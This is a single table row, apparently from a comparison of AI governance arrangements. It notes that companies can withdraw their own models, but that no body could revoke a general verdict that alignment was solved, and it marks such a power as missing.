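| Power to reopen | Companies can withdraw their own models, but nobody could revoke a general verdict that alignment was solved | Missing |
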